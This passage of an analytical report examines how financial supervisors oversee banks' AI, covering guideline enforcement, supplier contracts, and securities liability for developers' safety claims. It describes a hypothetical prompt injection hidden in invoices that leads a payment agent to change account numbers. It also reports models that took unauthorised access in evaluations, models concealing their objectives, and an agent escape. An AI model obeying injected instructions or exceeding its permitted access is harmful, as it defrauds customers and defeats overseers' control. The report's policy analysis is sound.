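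Dutch banks can go to court more easily but seldom do. Allen & Overy call bunq's decision to sue "an unusual move" and say that few such cases reach the appeals tribunal. bunq (2022) claimed that it was the first bank to sue a regulator over such a fundamental issue because others preferred to settle their disputes with DNB in private. bunq had an interest in presenting itself as brave, but the law firm's account broadly agrees with bunq's.

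Suing often isn't worth the money either. If an instruction would cost a bank €2 million to follow, and the bank has a 40 percent chance of overturning it, a lawsuit is worth €800,000 on average. Legal fees of €600,000 would leave an expected gain of only €200,000, and a delayed merger approval could easily cost more than that. bunq waited more than three years for its ruling, and a bank that has to follow the instruction during such a wait may spend most of the €2 million before it wins.

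Trade associations are better placed to sue than individual firms because they have no licence to lose and can spread the cost among their members. Banking associations brought the British and French cases, and industry associations joined the power companies against the EPA. But an association can usually challenge only a published text, since it may never learn how an examiner applied that text to one bank in private. Courts therefore have more opportunity to review the wording of AI guidelines than how examiners use them, even though that use is what turns a guideline into a de facto obligation.

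bunq's later fine may discourage other banks, but it is poor evidence of retaliation. bunq did accuse DNB of unfairness, which DNB denied. The fine concerned separate failings, and DNB had found inadequate monitoring in 24 of the 36 customer files it assessed.

### The rule-of-law objection

In *Appalachian Power*, the D.C. Circuit described a familiar sequence in which Congress passes a broad statute, the agency adds broad regulations, and over the years its staff issue memos that explain and often expand those regulations. The court wrote, "Law is made, without notice and comment, without public participation", and added that the agency may also hope to avoid judicial review.

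Joosen makes a similar complaint about the Netherlands. When the Dutch financial supervision act took effect in 2007, the government promised that firms could apply its broad duties in their own way. Supervisors have since published so much guidance that firms feel bound by detailed rules. Some of this guidance can introduce requirements that do not follow directly from the law, such as appointing a chief risk officer or carrying out internal audits at set intervals. In Joosen's view, supervisors can end up setting more rules than the legislature intended, without enough democratic legitimacy or legal protection for firms.

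Supervisors can reply that guidelines keep pace with AI better than statutes do. Guidelines can also be more proportionate, since a small insurer can explain why it needs fewer controls than a global bank, whereas a binding rule may allow no exception. Firms often ask for guidance. Joosen notes that smaller firms sometimes want more detail because they lack the staff to interpret broad duties, while larger ones would rather decide for themselves. Ouseley observed that British banks had not wanted a comprehensive code either, and the FSA warned that it would have to write more prescriptive rules if it stopped relying on its Principles.

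These are good reasons to publish guidelines, but they don't justify punishing every departure from them. A firm can ask what its supervisor expects without agreeing that only one answer is acceptable. The complaint that guidelines are undemocratic is weaker than it looks, because legislatures voted for the general duties and can overrule a supervisor's interpretation. Authorities also often consult on guidelines. Singapore's MAS, for example, took comments on its AI draft for 11 weeks. The lack of review is a more serious problem, because consultation does not help a bank whose examiner later applies the text rigidly in a confidential examination.

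Joosen would rely on courts to limit how supervisors use guidance. A judge should respect a firm's interpretation of a broad duty if the firm has justified it and weighed the risks, and should side with the supervisor only if the justification is inadequate or clearly conflicts with the duty's purpose. This would protect careful firms that are willing to sue.

### When a guideline can support a sanction

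No court has adopted a single test for AI guidelines, and the four rulings come from different legal systems. But a sanction that refers to one should be reasonably safe if the supervisor can establish the following:

1. A binding duty covers the firm's conduct, and the supervisor charges the firm with breaching that duty. The guideline must not contradict a more specific rule.
2. The firm could have known what the duty required when it acted, from the guideline or from other sources.
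3. The supervisor has considered whether the firm met the duty in some other way.
4. Evidence from the firm itself shows that it fell short.

A bank's software might raise 10,000 alerts a month about possible money laundering. The supervisor's guideline recommends that a person review every alert, but the bank lets a second AI model close 9,000 of them and sends only the other 1,000 to its staff. The law requires the bank to monitor customers continuously, as Dutch law does, but does not specify how. Departing from the guideline would not by itself justify a fine.

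The supervisor could take a random sample of 500 alerts that the model had closed. If the bank should have investigated 60 of them, it is probably missing about 1,080 such alerts a month, which is strong evidence that its monitoring is inadequate. The supervisor could then use the guideline to help show that the bank had been warned of the risk and that a competent bank would have had someone check the model's decisions.

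If the supervisor found only two such alerts, the estimate would be about 36 a month. The bank could reasonably argue that its monitoring was adequate, especially if its staff had missed more when they read every alert. The supervisor might still have a case over those two customers, since DNB notes that Dutch law can allow a fine for failings in a single customer's file. But it would have to prove what the bank had missed about each one, and could not do so just by showing that the bank used a model.

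## How duties about suppliers reach AI developers

Supervisors hold a financial firm responsible for work it buys from other companies, as the PRA did when TSB relied on SABIS. The bank whose AI model closed money-laundering alerts would therefore still be responsible if another company had built the model, and it would have to get the answers to supervisors' questions from that company.

Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that a Bank of England and FCA survey found outside companies' AI in just over half of the systems that matter most to UK financial firms. The figure includes any bought-in AI, so it doesn't show how many of these systems use a frontier model. McKenzie (2026) warns in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for systems they did not design and have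 no real insight into.

### What a firm needs and what developers supply

In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued joint guidance on third-party risk. It covers five stages of a supplier relationship: planning, due diligence, contract, monitoring and termination. Other supervisors use similar stages, and at each one a firm that rents a frontier model needs the developer to provide something different.

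| Stage | What the firm needs | What developers commonly offer | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | Evidence that the model is secure and suits the task | A system card and an outside auditor's security report | Results on the firm's own kind of work, details of the training data |
| Contract | Audit rights, limits on the use of its data, compensation for failures | Standard terms on data and confidentiality | Broad audit rights, any promise of accurate answers |
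| Monitoring | Warning of changes and incidents | Fixed model versions, status pages, notice of security breaches | Notice of changes to safety filters, news of problems at other customers |
| Exit | Time to move and a workable replacement | Notice before a model's retirement, deletion of the firm's data | A replacement that behaves the same way |

A system card describes a new model's abilities and risks and the tests its developer ran before release. Developers write system cards for a broad public, and much of the content concerns dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A bank can use some of it, such as the results on how easily outsiders can manipulate the model. But a bank that wants to summarise mortgage files needs to know how often the model misreads an income figure, and it will probably have to measure that itself. The auditor's report covers how the developer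 protects its computers and its customers' data, but gives little evidence on the quality of the model's answers.

Developers' published terms protect them fairly well. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic capped most claims at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a bank that paid $2 million a year and lost $30 million through a faulty model could recover at most $2 million, and only if it showed that the developer had broken the contract. Large banks can negotiate better terms, but those contracts are usually confidential.

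Changes to a model make monitoring particularly difficult. A bank that has spent months testing one version can usually keep using it, because developers sell versions that stay the same until they retire them. But the developer may still change the software around the model, such as the filter that screens requests, and the bank may notice only when the agent starts to refuse ordinary work. When the developer retires that version, the bank has to switch to another. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. With only 60 days' notice, a bank that needs 90 days to test a replacement would be a month short unless it had already started.

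### Singapore's expectations about suppliers

MAS reviewed banks' use of AI in 2024. Roughly one of the about fifty pages in its information paper on the review, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), covers third-party AI. In the guidelines of October 2026, managing the risks of third-party AI is one of four key expectations, Xinhua reported.

The draft of November 2025 gives the best idea of what MAS wants firms to do. According to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026), a firm would test a supplier's model on its own data, assess how much it depended on any one supplier, plan for the supplier's failure, and seek contract terms on audits and notice of changes. The draft also called for "compensatory testing" where a supplier had disclosed too little. MAS evidently expected some suppliers to withhold information,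 and it made the buyer responsible for the extra testing.

ASIFMA asked MAS what would count as inadequate disclosure, especially for commercial and open-source models. Its members also complained that suppliers often changed their AI without telling firms, which then couldn't assess the changes. ASIFMA wanted the expectations on notice to focus on general-purpose AI providers that have a direct contract with a firm, and gave ChatGPT as an example. This would have spared most suppliers but applied the expectations directly to frontier developers.

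ASIFMA also argued that suppliers should stay accountable for whatever they control, and proposed talks on how to divide responsibility between them and their customers. It wanted clearer expectations about the assurances suppliers give, such as certificates. This is reasonable, because a bank cannot repair a model it only rents. But MAS does not supervise the developer, so the developer's share of the responsibility would have to come mainly from the contract.

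Most ASIFMA members wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that a firm buys, not AI that a supplier uses to deliver some other service. The final guidelines appear to cover both, according to CNA's summary. Baker McKenzie listed third-party AI among the draft's life cycle controls, so the expectations about suppliers probably apply from October 2028, when the other controls do.

### Contract terms that European law requires

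The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding law and has applied since January 2025. It covers digital services broadly enough to include an AI model that a bank uses over the internet. The bank must keep a register of its technology contracts, consider whether it depends too much on one supplier, and include certain terms in each contract.

Every contract must cover, among other things, where the supplier keeps the data, how the bank recovers it if the supplier becomes insolvent, and what help the supplier gives during an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also require the supplier to warn the bank of developments that could materially affect the service, submit to inspections and audits by the bank and its supervisor, and continue the service for a transition period when the bank leaves.

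A developer that wants European banks to run payments on its model therefore has to accept audit rights in some form, or let a cloud company sell the model on terms that include them. This requirement is much stronger than expecting a firm to seek such rights. However, DORA allows the parties to agree on another form of assurance where an audit would affect the supplier's other customers, and developers with thousands of customers will often ask for that.

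Parliament and member states wrote DORA to keep services secure and available. A right to inspect how a developer runs its service may well cover how the developer stops intruders from reading a bank's data. It is less clear that it covers the developer's tests of whether the model deceives users, and harder still to argue that it covers tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

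### What US agencies ask about suppliers' models

The US guidance of 2023 recommends many of the terms that DORA requires, but makes none of them compulsory. The agencies accepted that a bank may lack the bargaining power to get the terms it wants. In that case, the bank should work out what risk remains and decide whether to accept it, find another supplier or do the work itself. If a supplier withholds information, the bank should record the gap and consider extra controls. The agencies also suggested that banks might do better by negotiating as a group, as long as they complied with antitrust law.

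Suppliers face lighter demands under SR 26-2, the model guidance of April 2026, than under SR 11-7, its 2011 predecessor. The 2011 guidance called on banks to obtain evidence of how a supplier had developed its model, validate the model independently, and plan for the loss of the supplier. In SR 26-2 the agencies acknowledge that a model's proprietary parts may limit what a bank can see, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They describe sound practice as understanding the model, monitoring it, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. They no longer explicitly ask for contingency plans, a change that the law firm thinks banks heavily dependent on suppliers should consider carefully.

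This probably weakens banks in negotiations. In 2022, a bank buying a credit model could tell the seller that its examiner expected evidence of how the model was built. The seller can now reply that the agencies themselves treat some secrecy as normal. But banks did not always get that evidence under SR 11-7, and a supplier that refused to show its code in 2022 could often sell the model anyway.

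SR 26-2 does not cover frontier models, but Sullivan & Cromwell note that banks are still expected to manage them under their general risk practices. The 2023 guidance is therefore the main text on buying them. A bank that rents both a credit model and a frontier model could face fuller expectations about the frontier model's supplier than about the credit model's. For either model, an OCC or FDIC examiner who finds a gap must still meet the new tests before issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA).

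### A bank asks for test results and the developer refuses

Suppose a bank wants to use a frontier model as an agent that reads the invoices its business customers receive from suppliers and prepares the payments. A criminal could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to change the account number. The developer reports in its system card that attacks of this kind succeeded in 1 percent of its tests. The bank asks for the full pre-release results, broken down by type of attack, and the report from an outside company that ran some of the tests.

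The developer refuses, arguing that the details would help attackers, that its agreement with the outside tester is confidential, and that it gives these results to no customer. The first reason is fairly good, since a breakdown of successful attacks would be valuable to criminals if a bank leaked it.

The bank can run its own tests. It hides instructions in 2,000 sample invoices, and the agent obeys 30 of them, or 1.5 percent. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate for invoices like these is probably between 1 and 2 percent. If the bank expects 400 malicious invoices a month, it can expect about six altered payments. It decides to require an employee to approve every payment to a new account. The tests cost $150,000, and the bank must repeat them for each new version of the model, so three versions a year would cost $450,000.

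An examiner in Singapore would probably be satisfied, because the bank has done the compensatory testing that MAS proposed. A US examiner following the 2023 guidance would want a record of the refusal and of the extra control. A European bank would have more leverage, because payments are almost certainly a critical or important function under DORA, so the contract must include audit rights. The bank could also argue that the results are relevant to the security of the service. The developer might then offer a summary or let the bank's staff read the report in a secure room, and most banks would probably accept.

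In Singapore and the United States, a developer loses nothing by refusing to give a bank evidence about its model. The bank pays for tests itself and reduces its own risk, as its supervisor wanted. But it tests only for what could hurt the bank. It has no reason to check whether the model could help design a virus or would try to escape human control, so a compensating control like this can't replace the developer's evidence on those questions.

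### Supervisors with direct powers over suppliers

When hundreds of banks depend on one supplier, having each bank question it separately is a poor way to find out what would happen if it failed. The European Union and the United Kingdom have therefore given authorities direct powers over the most important suppliers. US agencies have had a broader power for decades.

In November 2025 the European Union designated 19 technology companies as critical to its financial sector, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. Under DORA, one of the three European financial authorities leads oversight of each designated supplier. That authority can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations.

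A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with revenue of $40 billion a year, the limit would be about $1.1 million a day, or about $200 million over six months. The authorities can't impose this penalty on a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, though, national supervisors can make financial firms suspend or stop their use of the service.

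Britain began later. The FCA's *Critical third parties* defines these as suppliers whose disruption or failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury chooses them, usually on the regulators' recommendation, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. It named parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). The resulting list of nine again does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

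These suppliers must manage the risks to their systemic services and communicate openly with regulators and customers, particularly during major incidents. They must also submit annual self-assessments, as Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* reports. The rules also cover governance and the suppliers' own supply chains, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

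The powers cover only the resilience of services to British financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, which also distinguishes designation from authorisation. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* quotes the Treasury as excluding "firms' wider operations". International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* notes that banks keep their duties of due diligence, risk management and contingency planning when a supplier is designated.

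Cloud companies host many of the frontier models that banks use. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's. If enough banks came to depend on a hosted model, regulators could treat the hosting as a systemic service and ask whether it would survive an outage. They might also ask how Amazon manages its dependence on Anthropic, since the rules cover Amazon's supply chain. These questions would be about whether banks could still reach the model, so they would not address the risk of the model giving dangerous answers.

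Of the frontier developers, Google comes closest to direct oversight, because it trains the Gemini models and sells them through a designated cloud company. Regulators could reasonably ask Google Cloud how reliable Gemini is as a service to banks, but it would be much harder for them to use the same powers to ask Google DeepMind why it considered a new model safe to release.

The Treasury Committee had wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI providers and cloud companies by the end of 2026. A few weeks before that deadline, the Treasury had designated only the cloud companies. It may have good reason to wait, because a bank can manage for a day without a model that drafts letters but may be unable to take payments if it loses its cloud service. The case for designating a developer will strengthen if banks give its models more essential work. However, the Treasury expects the list of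 designated companies to stay small. British and European authorities have agreed to coordinate their oversight, so if one designates a developer, the other is likely to pay attention to it too.

In the US, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets a bank's federal supervisor regulate and examine certain services that an outside company performs for the bank, as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The supervisor does not have to designate the company first. This power is wider than the European and British ones, because an examiner who could question a bank about the accuracy of a model it had built could ask the supplier the same question.

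How far the Act covers frontier models is uncertain. Congress had in mind companies that sorted cheques, calculated interest and kept accounts, and the Act lists these tasks along with other clerical, statistical or similar functions. A model that records transactions fits this description well, but one that advises the marketing department does not. The Act concerns only services to banks, so a developer does not come under it by supplying the same model to an insurer or investment adviser.

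Agencies examine some large technology suppliers under the Act, but they keep the reports confidential and share them only with the suppliers' client banks. No examination of a frontier developer appears to be public. An agency that examined one would look for risks to banks, and the agencies' new focus on material financial harm makes a broad inquiry into model safety unlikely.

The Act has one fairly direct effect on suppliers. Under a rule the agencies adopted in 2021, a company that provides covered services must tell its bank customers as soon as possible about a computer security incident that materially disrupts those services for four hours or more. A developer whose service fell within the Act would have to give this notice regardless of its standard terms, but not when a model stayed online and gave bad advice.

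### Whether banks can move a developer

A single bank has little bargaining power over a large developer. If the developer's annual revenue is $40 billion and the bank pays it $20 million a year, the bank accounts for 0.05 percent of that revenue. The developer won't rewrite its contracts or reveal its test results to keep the bank's business. The bank has few alternatives, since only a handful of companies make models of similar quality and their terms are much alike. It could download a model with open weights, which anyone can run on their own computers, and would then control when the model changed. But it might have to accept a weaker model, and it would have to do more of the testing itself.

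Twenty-five such banks would together pay $500 million a year, or 1.25 percent of the developer's revenue. If they all asked for the same things, the developer could prepare one set of documents. Even at $5 million a year, this would be a cheap way to keep $500 million of sales. The banks could also save money by sharing tests. If each spent $150,000 on much the same tests of hidden instructions in invoices, they would spend $3.75 million in total, and a fraction of that could pay for one better test.

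Financial firms have done something similar with cloud companies. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a group of European firms, has audited large cloud suppliers jointly, so each supplier faces fewer separate inspections. In Singapore, ASIFMA cited a paper on cloud best practices for financial institutions as a model for dividing responsibility over AI. Cloud companies also began offering financial customers special contract terms once supervisors expected banks to have audit rights.

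In July 2026 MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed a taskforce to strengthen the industry's collective defences against the cyber and technology risks of frontier AI, according to Tan. Its members could agree on a list of questions for developers, although it is not a buyers' group. A few demanding customers could set a standard for the whole market this way, because a developer that had answered the list for banks could give the same answers to hospitals and insurers with almost no extra work, and a rival that refused to answer would look worse by comparison.

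Competition among banks could weaken their bargaining power with AI developers. A bank that holds out for better terms goes without the model while a rival accepts the standard contract and starts using it. Supervisors also reduce the pressure to hold out when they accept compensating controls. Banks can share information about a supplier, but a joint refusal to buy could violate antitrust law. Many banks will also avoid the negotiation by renting the model through a cloud company they already use. Their existing terms with that company may cover security and outages well but leave out how the developer trained and tested the model.

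Banks will probably get better documents and longer notice of changes, because developers can provide these with little effort and every bank wants them. Legal requirements should help banks negotiate other terms more than their budgets do. A developer can ignore a bank's preference for audit rights, but DORA bars European banks from signing contracts for critical functions without them, so a developer that refused would lose all of those customers at once.

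A developer is less likely to accept demands that affect a release. If it expects a new model to bring in $12 billion a year, a month's delay for extra testing would put off about $1 billion of sales, twice what the 25 banks pay in a year. The banks are also unlikely to ask for the delay, because they would mostly want the new model as soon as their competitors have it, and they can protect themselves by testing it before they use it.

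## When safety promises become statements to investors

A developer can refuse a bank's request for test results and still sell its models. It has less freedom when it sells shares, because securities law governs what it tells investors, and both investors and the SEC can enforce that law against it directly.

Anthropic put itself in this position in 2026 by going public. It announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the SEC (Anthropic, 2026), and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. The Associated Press reported that on 19 November the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each. SEC staff review such filings for completeness but do not judge whether the company is a good investment or its products are safe. The cover page states that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the accuracy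 of the prospectus.

Other companies with public shareholders own frontier developers. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Meta trains its own models, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, has also filed a prospectus. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, which is still private. In a group as large as Alphabet, a safety failure at the AI unit would affect a smaller share of the business, so investors may find it harder to show that the failure mattered to them.

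### Liability for a false statement

The two most important provisions are Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 and Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 11 covers the registration statement, which a company files before it offers shares to the public, while Rule 10b-5 covers fraud in buying and selling securities generally. Although their other elements differ, both require an investor to point to a false statement of a material fact, or to a missing fact that made the company's other statements misleading. Section 11 also covers material facts that the company left out when the law required it to disclose them.

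| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement, as it stood when it took effect | Any statement connected with trading in securities, including websites and interviews |
| State of mind | Irrelevant for the company | Intent to deceive, or recklessness |
| Reliance | Investors usually need not prove it | Investors must prove it, though courts presume it for widely traded shares |
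| Cause of the loss | The company must show that something else caused it | Investors must show that the falsehood caused it |
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | Buyers and sellers who lost money, and the SEC |

The Supreme Court described a company's liability under Section 11 as "virtually absolute" in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983). Directors, the officers who sign and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable, but they can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of Anthropic's underwriters, therefore had a reason to ask for the evidence behind its safety claims. Because Anthropic needed underwriters to sell its shares, they also had more leverage than a bank that only pays to use a model, but outsiders do not know what they asked for.

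Under Section 11, an investor can recover at most the difference between what she paid, counting no more than the offering price, and what the shares were worth when she sued or what she sold them for before that. By 4 December, according to Fortune, Anthropic's shares were about 45 percent above the $83 offering price, at roughly $120. Someone who bought at $120 and saw the shares fall to $90 would have no Section 11 damages, because $90 is still above the offering price. She would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove intent or recklessness.

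The SEC cannot sue under Section 11, but it can sue over the same false statement under Section 17(a) of the 1933 Act. It does not have to show that any investor lost money, and in some cases it has to prove only negligence.

A listed company must also maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting important information to the managers who decide what to tell investors. The chief executive and finance chief certify these controls every quarter. Of all the duties in securities law, the duty to maintain these controls is the most like the general duties of banks and insurers, because the SEC can enforce it without proving that a statement was false. In 2021 First American, a US title insurer, paid a penalty of about $488,000 because its security staff had known for months about a flaw that exposed customers' documents, but nobody had told the executives who made public statements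 about it.

At an AI developer, adequate disclosure controls might require the safety team to tell the lawyers who draft the quarterly report when a model escapes from a test environment. But one failure to tell them does not prove that the controls were inadequate. A federal judge rejected a disclosure-controls claim against the software company SolarWinds in 2024 for roughly that reason. Its staff had misjudged the seriousness of several security incidents.

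### What Anthropic told investors

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. SpaceX had used 38 pages for its risk factors. Anthropic could still change the October draft, and Section 11 applies to the final version, which took effect in November.

Anthropic said in its SEC filing that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger. The wording does have a legal advantage, because people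 have plainly raised these concerns, whereas an estimate of the probability of catastrophe would invite an argument over whether management believed it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, said in September that the risk was above 10 percent within a decade and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued shortly afterwards that if the company was candid about the risk, it would help plaintiffs and hostile politicians, but if it gave a milder account, it would contradict a senior employee.

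The second danger is probably smaller than it sounds. Both men gave their estimates in public before the offering, so investors could take them into account. A court would ask whether repeating them in the prospectus would have changed the overall information available to investors. A plaintiff would have a much better case if managers had an alarming internal estimate that nobody outside the company had seen.

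Anthropic was more specific about its safeguards. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company warned its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Nolan adds that the company expects it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic also depends on these models for a growing share of its code and research, including its safety research.

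The filing also describes past incidents. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This statement can be checked, and if Anthropic's investigators had found such evidence and the final prospectus still denied it, investors would have the core of a Section 11 claim.

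Anthropic left itself considerable freedom to change course. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A board can defend many decisions as a reasonable balance of the three, including a fast release and a slow one. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will wait for industry-wide measures rather than slow down on its own, apart from accepting outside evaluators inside the company.

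The detailed promises are in a separate document, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company has revised several times since 2023. A false statement that appeared only in that policy would fall under Rule 10b-5. Section 11 would apply only if the prospectus repeated the statement.

### Which statements courts take seriously

Judges dismiss many investor suits before the parties exchange evidence, often because the company's statement was too vague. The leading case is *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), from the federal appeals court in New York. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures to comply with the law, and its code of ethics stressed integrity. In 2016 the government barred it from enrolling new customers in some of its Medicare plans because of serious failings, and the share price fell. The court called the resulting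 lawsuit "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud" and held that no reasonable investor would have relied on such general statements as assurance that Cigna complied with the law.

The law partly protects statements of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case under Section 11, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker does not believe it, if it contains a false fact, or if the speaker omits something important about its basis. A developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are effective" implies that it has looked into the matter. If its only test had shown that the safeguards failed half the time, the sentence could mislead investors even if the chief executive believed it.

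Forecasts are easier to defend after a company has listed than during its initial public offering. A 1995 statute protects listed companies' forecasts from private suits if they come with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded forecasts made in initial public offerings. Anthropic can therefore use this protection for a prediction in a later quarterly report, but not for one in its prospectus. Courts have a similar doctrine for forecasts with specific warnings, and it covers initial public offerings.

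A statement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court's test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) weighs both the probability of the event and its size. A 2 percent chance of an accident that would halve the value of a $1 trillion company is an expected loss of $10 billion, which is hard to call trivial. The test fits human extinction badly, because the shareholders and the courts would be gone along with the company, and nobody could collect damages. State of AI suggests that a warning of extinction is either the most material risk factor ever filed or a kind of statement to which materiality does not apply.

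Companies often warn investors that something bad "could" happen. In *In re Facebook* (2023), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that investors could sue over such a warning. Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders might misuse its users' data and that this could harm its business. The investors alleged that Facebook already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data. The court held that presenting the risk as hypothetical could mislead investors even if the misuse had not yet harmed the business. It was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling on the question. The SEC had fined Facebook $100 million in 2019 over similar statements.

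The same appeals court ruled against Alphabet in 2021 over its statement to investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Alphabet said this after Google had found a software flaw that exposed users' personal data, and after Google's lawyers had warned managers of the likely consequences of disclosing the flaw. Alphabet later settled the case for $350 million. The court's decisions bind the federal courts in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

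Anthropic's lawyers seem to have written the filing with these rulings in mind. ABC News quotes a warning that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Saying only that they "may" be circumvented would have been riskier. The rule on hypothetical risks therefore gives developers a strong reason to admit past failures, though they can often do so in general terms.

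### Penalties for claims about AI and about safety

The SEC's first penalties for exaggerated claims about AI were small. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Delphia had claimed for years that its algorithms used clients' own data to pick investments, but it had never built that ability. It admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the claim. The SEC relied on the Advisers Act, which does not normally apply to AI developers.

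Later cases involved other kinds of company. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto, a listed restaurant technology company, had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders, which still needed human help with most of them. It also found that Presto lacked adequate disclosure controls, but imposed no penalty. That April it sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. He had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers abroad completed them by hand. Nate was private, so OpenAI could not assume that staying private would protect it from a similar claim.

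None of these cases concerned safety, and the closest precedents come from other industries. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing told the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal review had already found a safety problem in the plane's flight-control software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. In 2022 Boeing paid the SEC $200 million, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million. The SEC's case concerned what Boeing and Muilenburg had told investors, and the agency had no authority over the software.

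Vale, a Brazilian mining company, told investors that outside auditors had certified its dams as stable. One collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of obtaining the certificates by misleading the auditors, and the company settled in 2023 for $55.9 million. The case is a warning for AI developers that cite outside tests, because a company can be liable for citing a favourable result to investors if it got that result by giving the tester incomplete information.

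A policy that a company publishes mainly for its customers can also lead to liability. SolarWinds described its security practices on its website, including its rules on passwords, while employees privately reported that the company did not follow them. The judge who rejected the disclosure-controls claim let the fraud claim over this web page continue, but dismissed claims over more general praise of the company's security. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, but the ruling on the web page could still help private investors who think a developer has misdescribed its safety practices.

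In November, four advocacy groups used a different law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in a California court (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They cite the escape of hundreds of OpenAI's agents in July, which they say the company took days to discover, and other attacks by AI models without human intervention. They want the court to order the companies to change their conduct, which an investor suing for damages under Section 11 cannot get. They do not need to own shares or show that a share price fell, but California law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The case had only just begun by early December.

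### Two promises

A hypothetical developer sells 100 million shares at $40 each. Its prospectus contains the sentences "we are committed to safety" and "we release no model before an outside test is complete". But it had already released one model two weeks before the outside tester finished. The tester later reports that the model helps criminals break into payment systems. Several large customers leave, and the shares fall to $31.

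Investors would probably lose if they sued over the commitment to safety. Like Cigna's praise of compliance, it contains nothing anyone could check. A company can be committed to safety and still make a bad decision, and the developer could point to the money it spends on testing. Investors would need unusual evidence, such as messages in which managers admitted the commitment was a pretence, or proof that the company had repeated the phrase to calm investors who were asking about this particular model. Even then, a judge might decide that nobody buys shares because of such a sentence.

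The promise about testing is much more dangerous for the company. It describes a present practice, so the protection for opinions and forecasts would not help. It also has no exceptions, and the release date and the tester's report show that it was false. The developer could argue that a testing policy does not matter to investors, but the loss of large customers after the report would be good evidence that it does.

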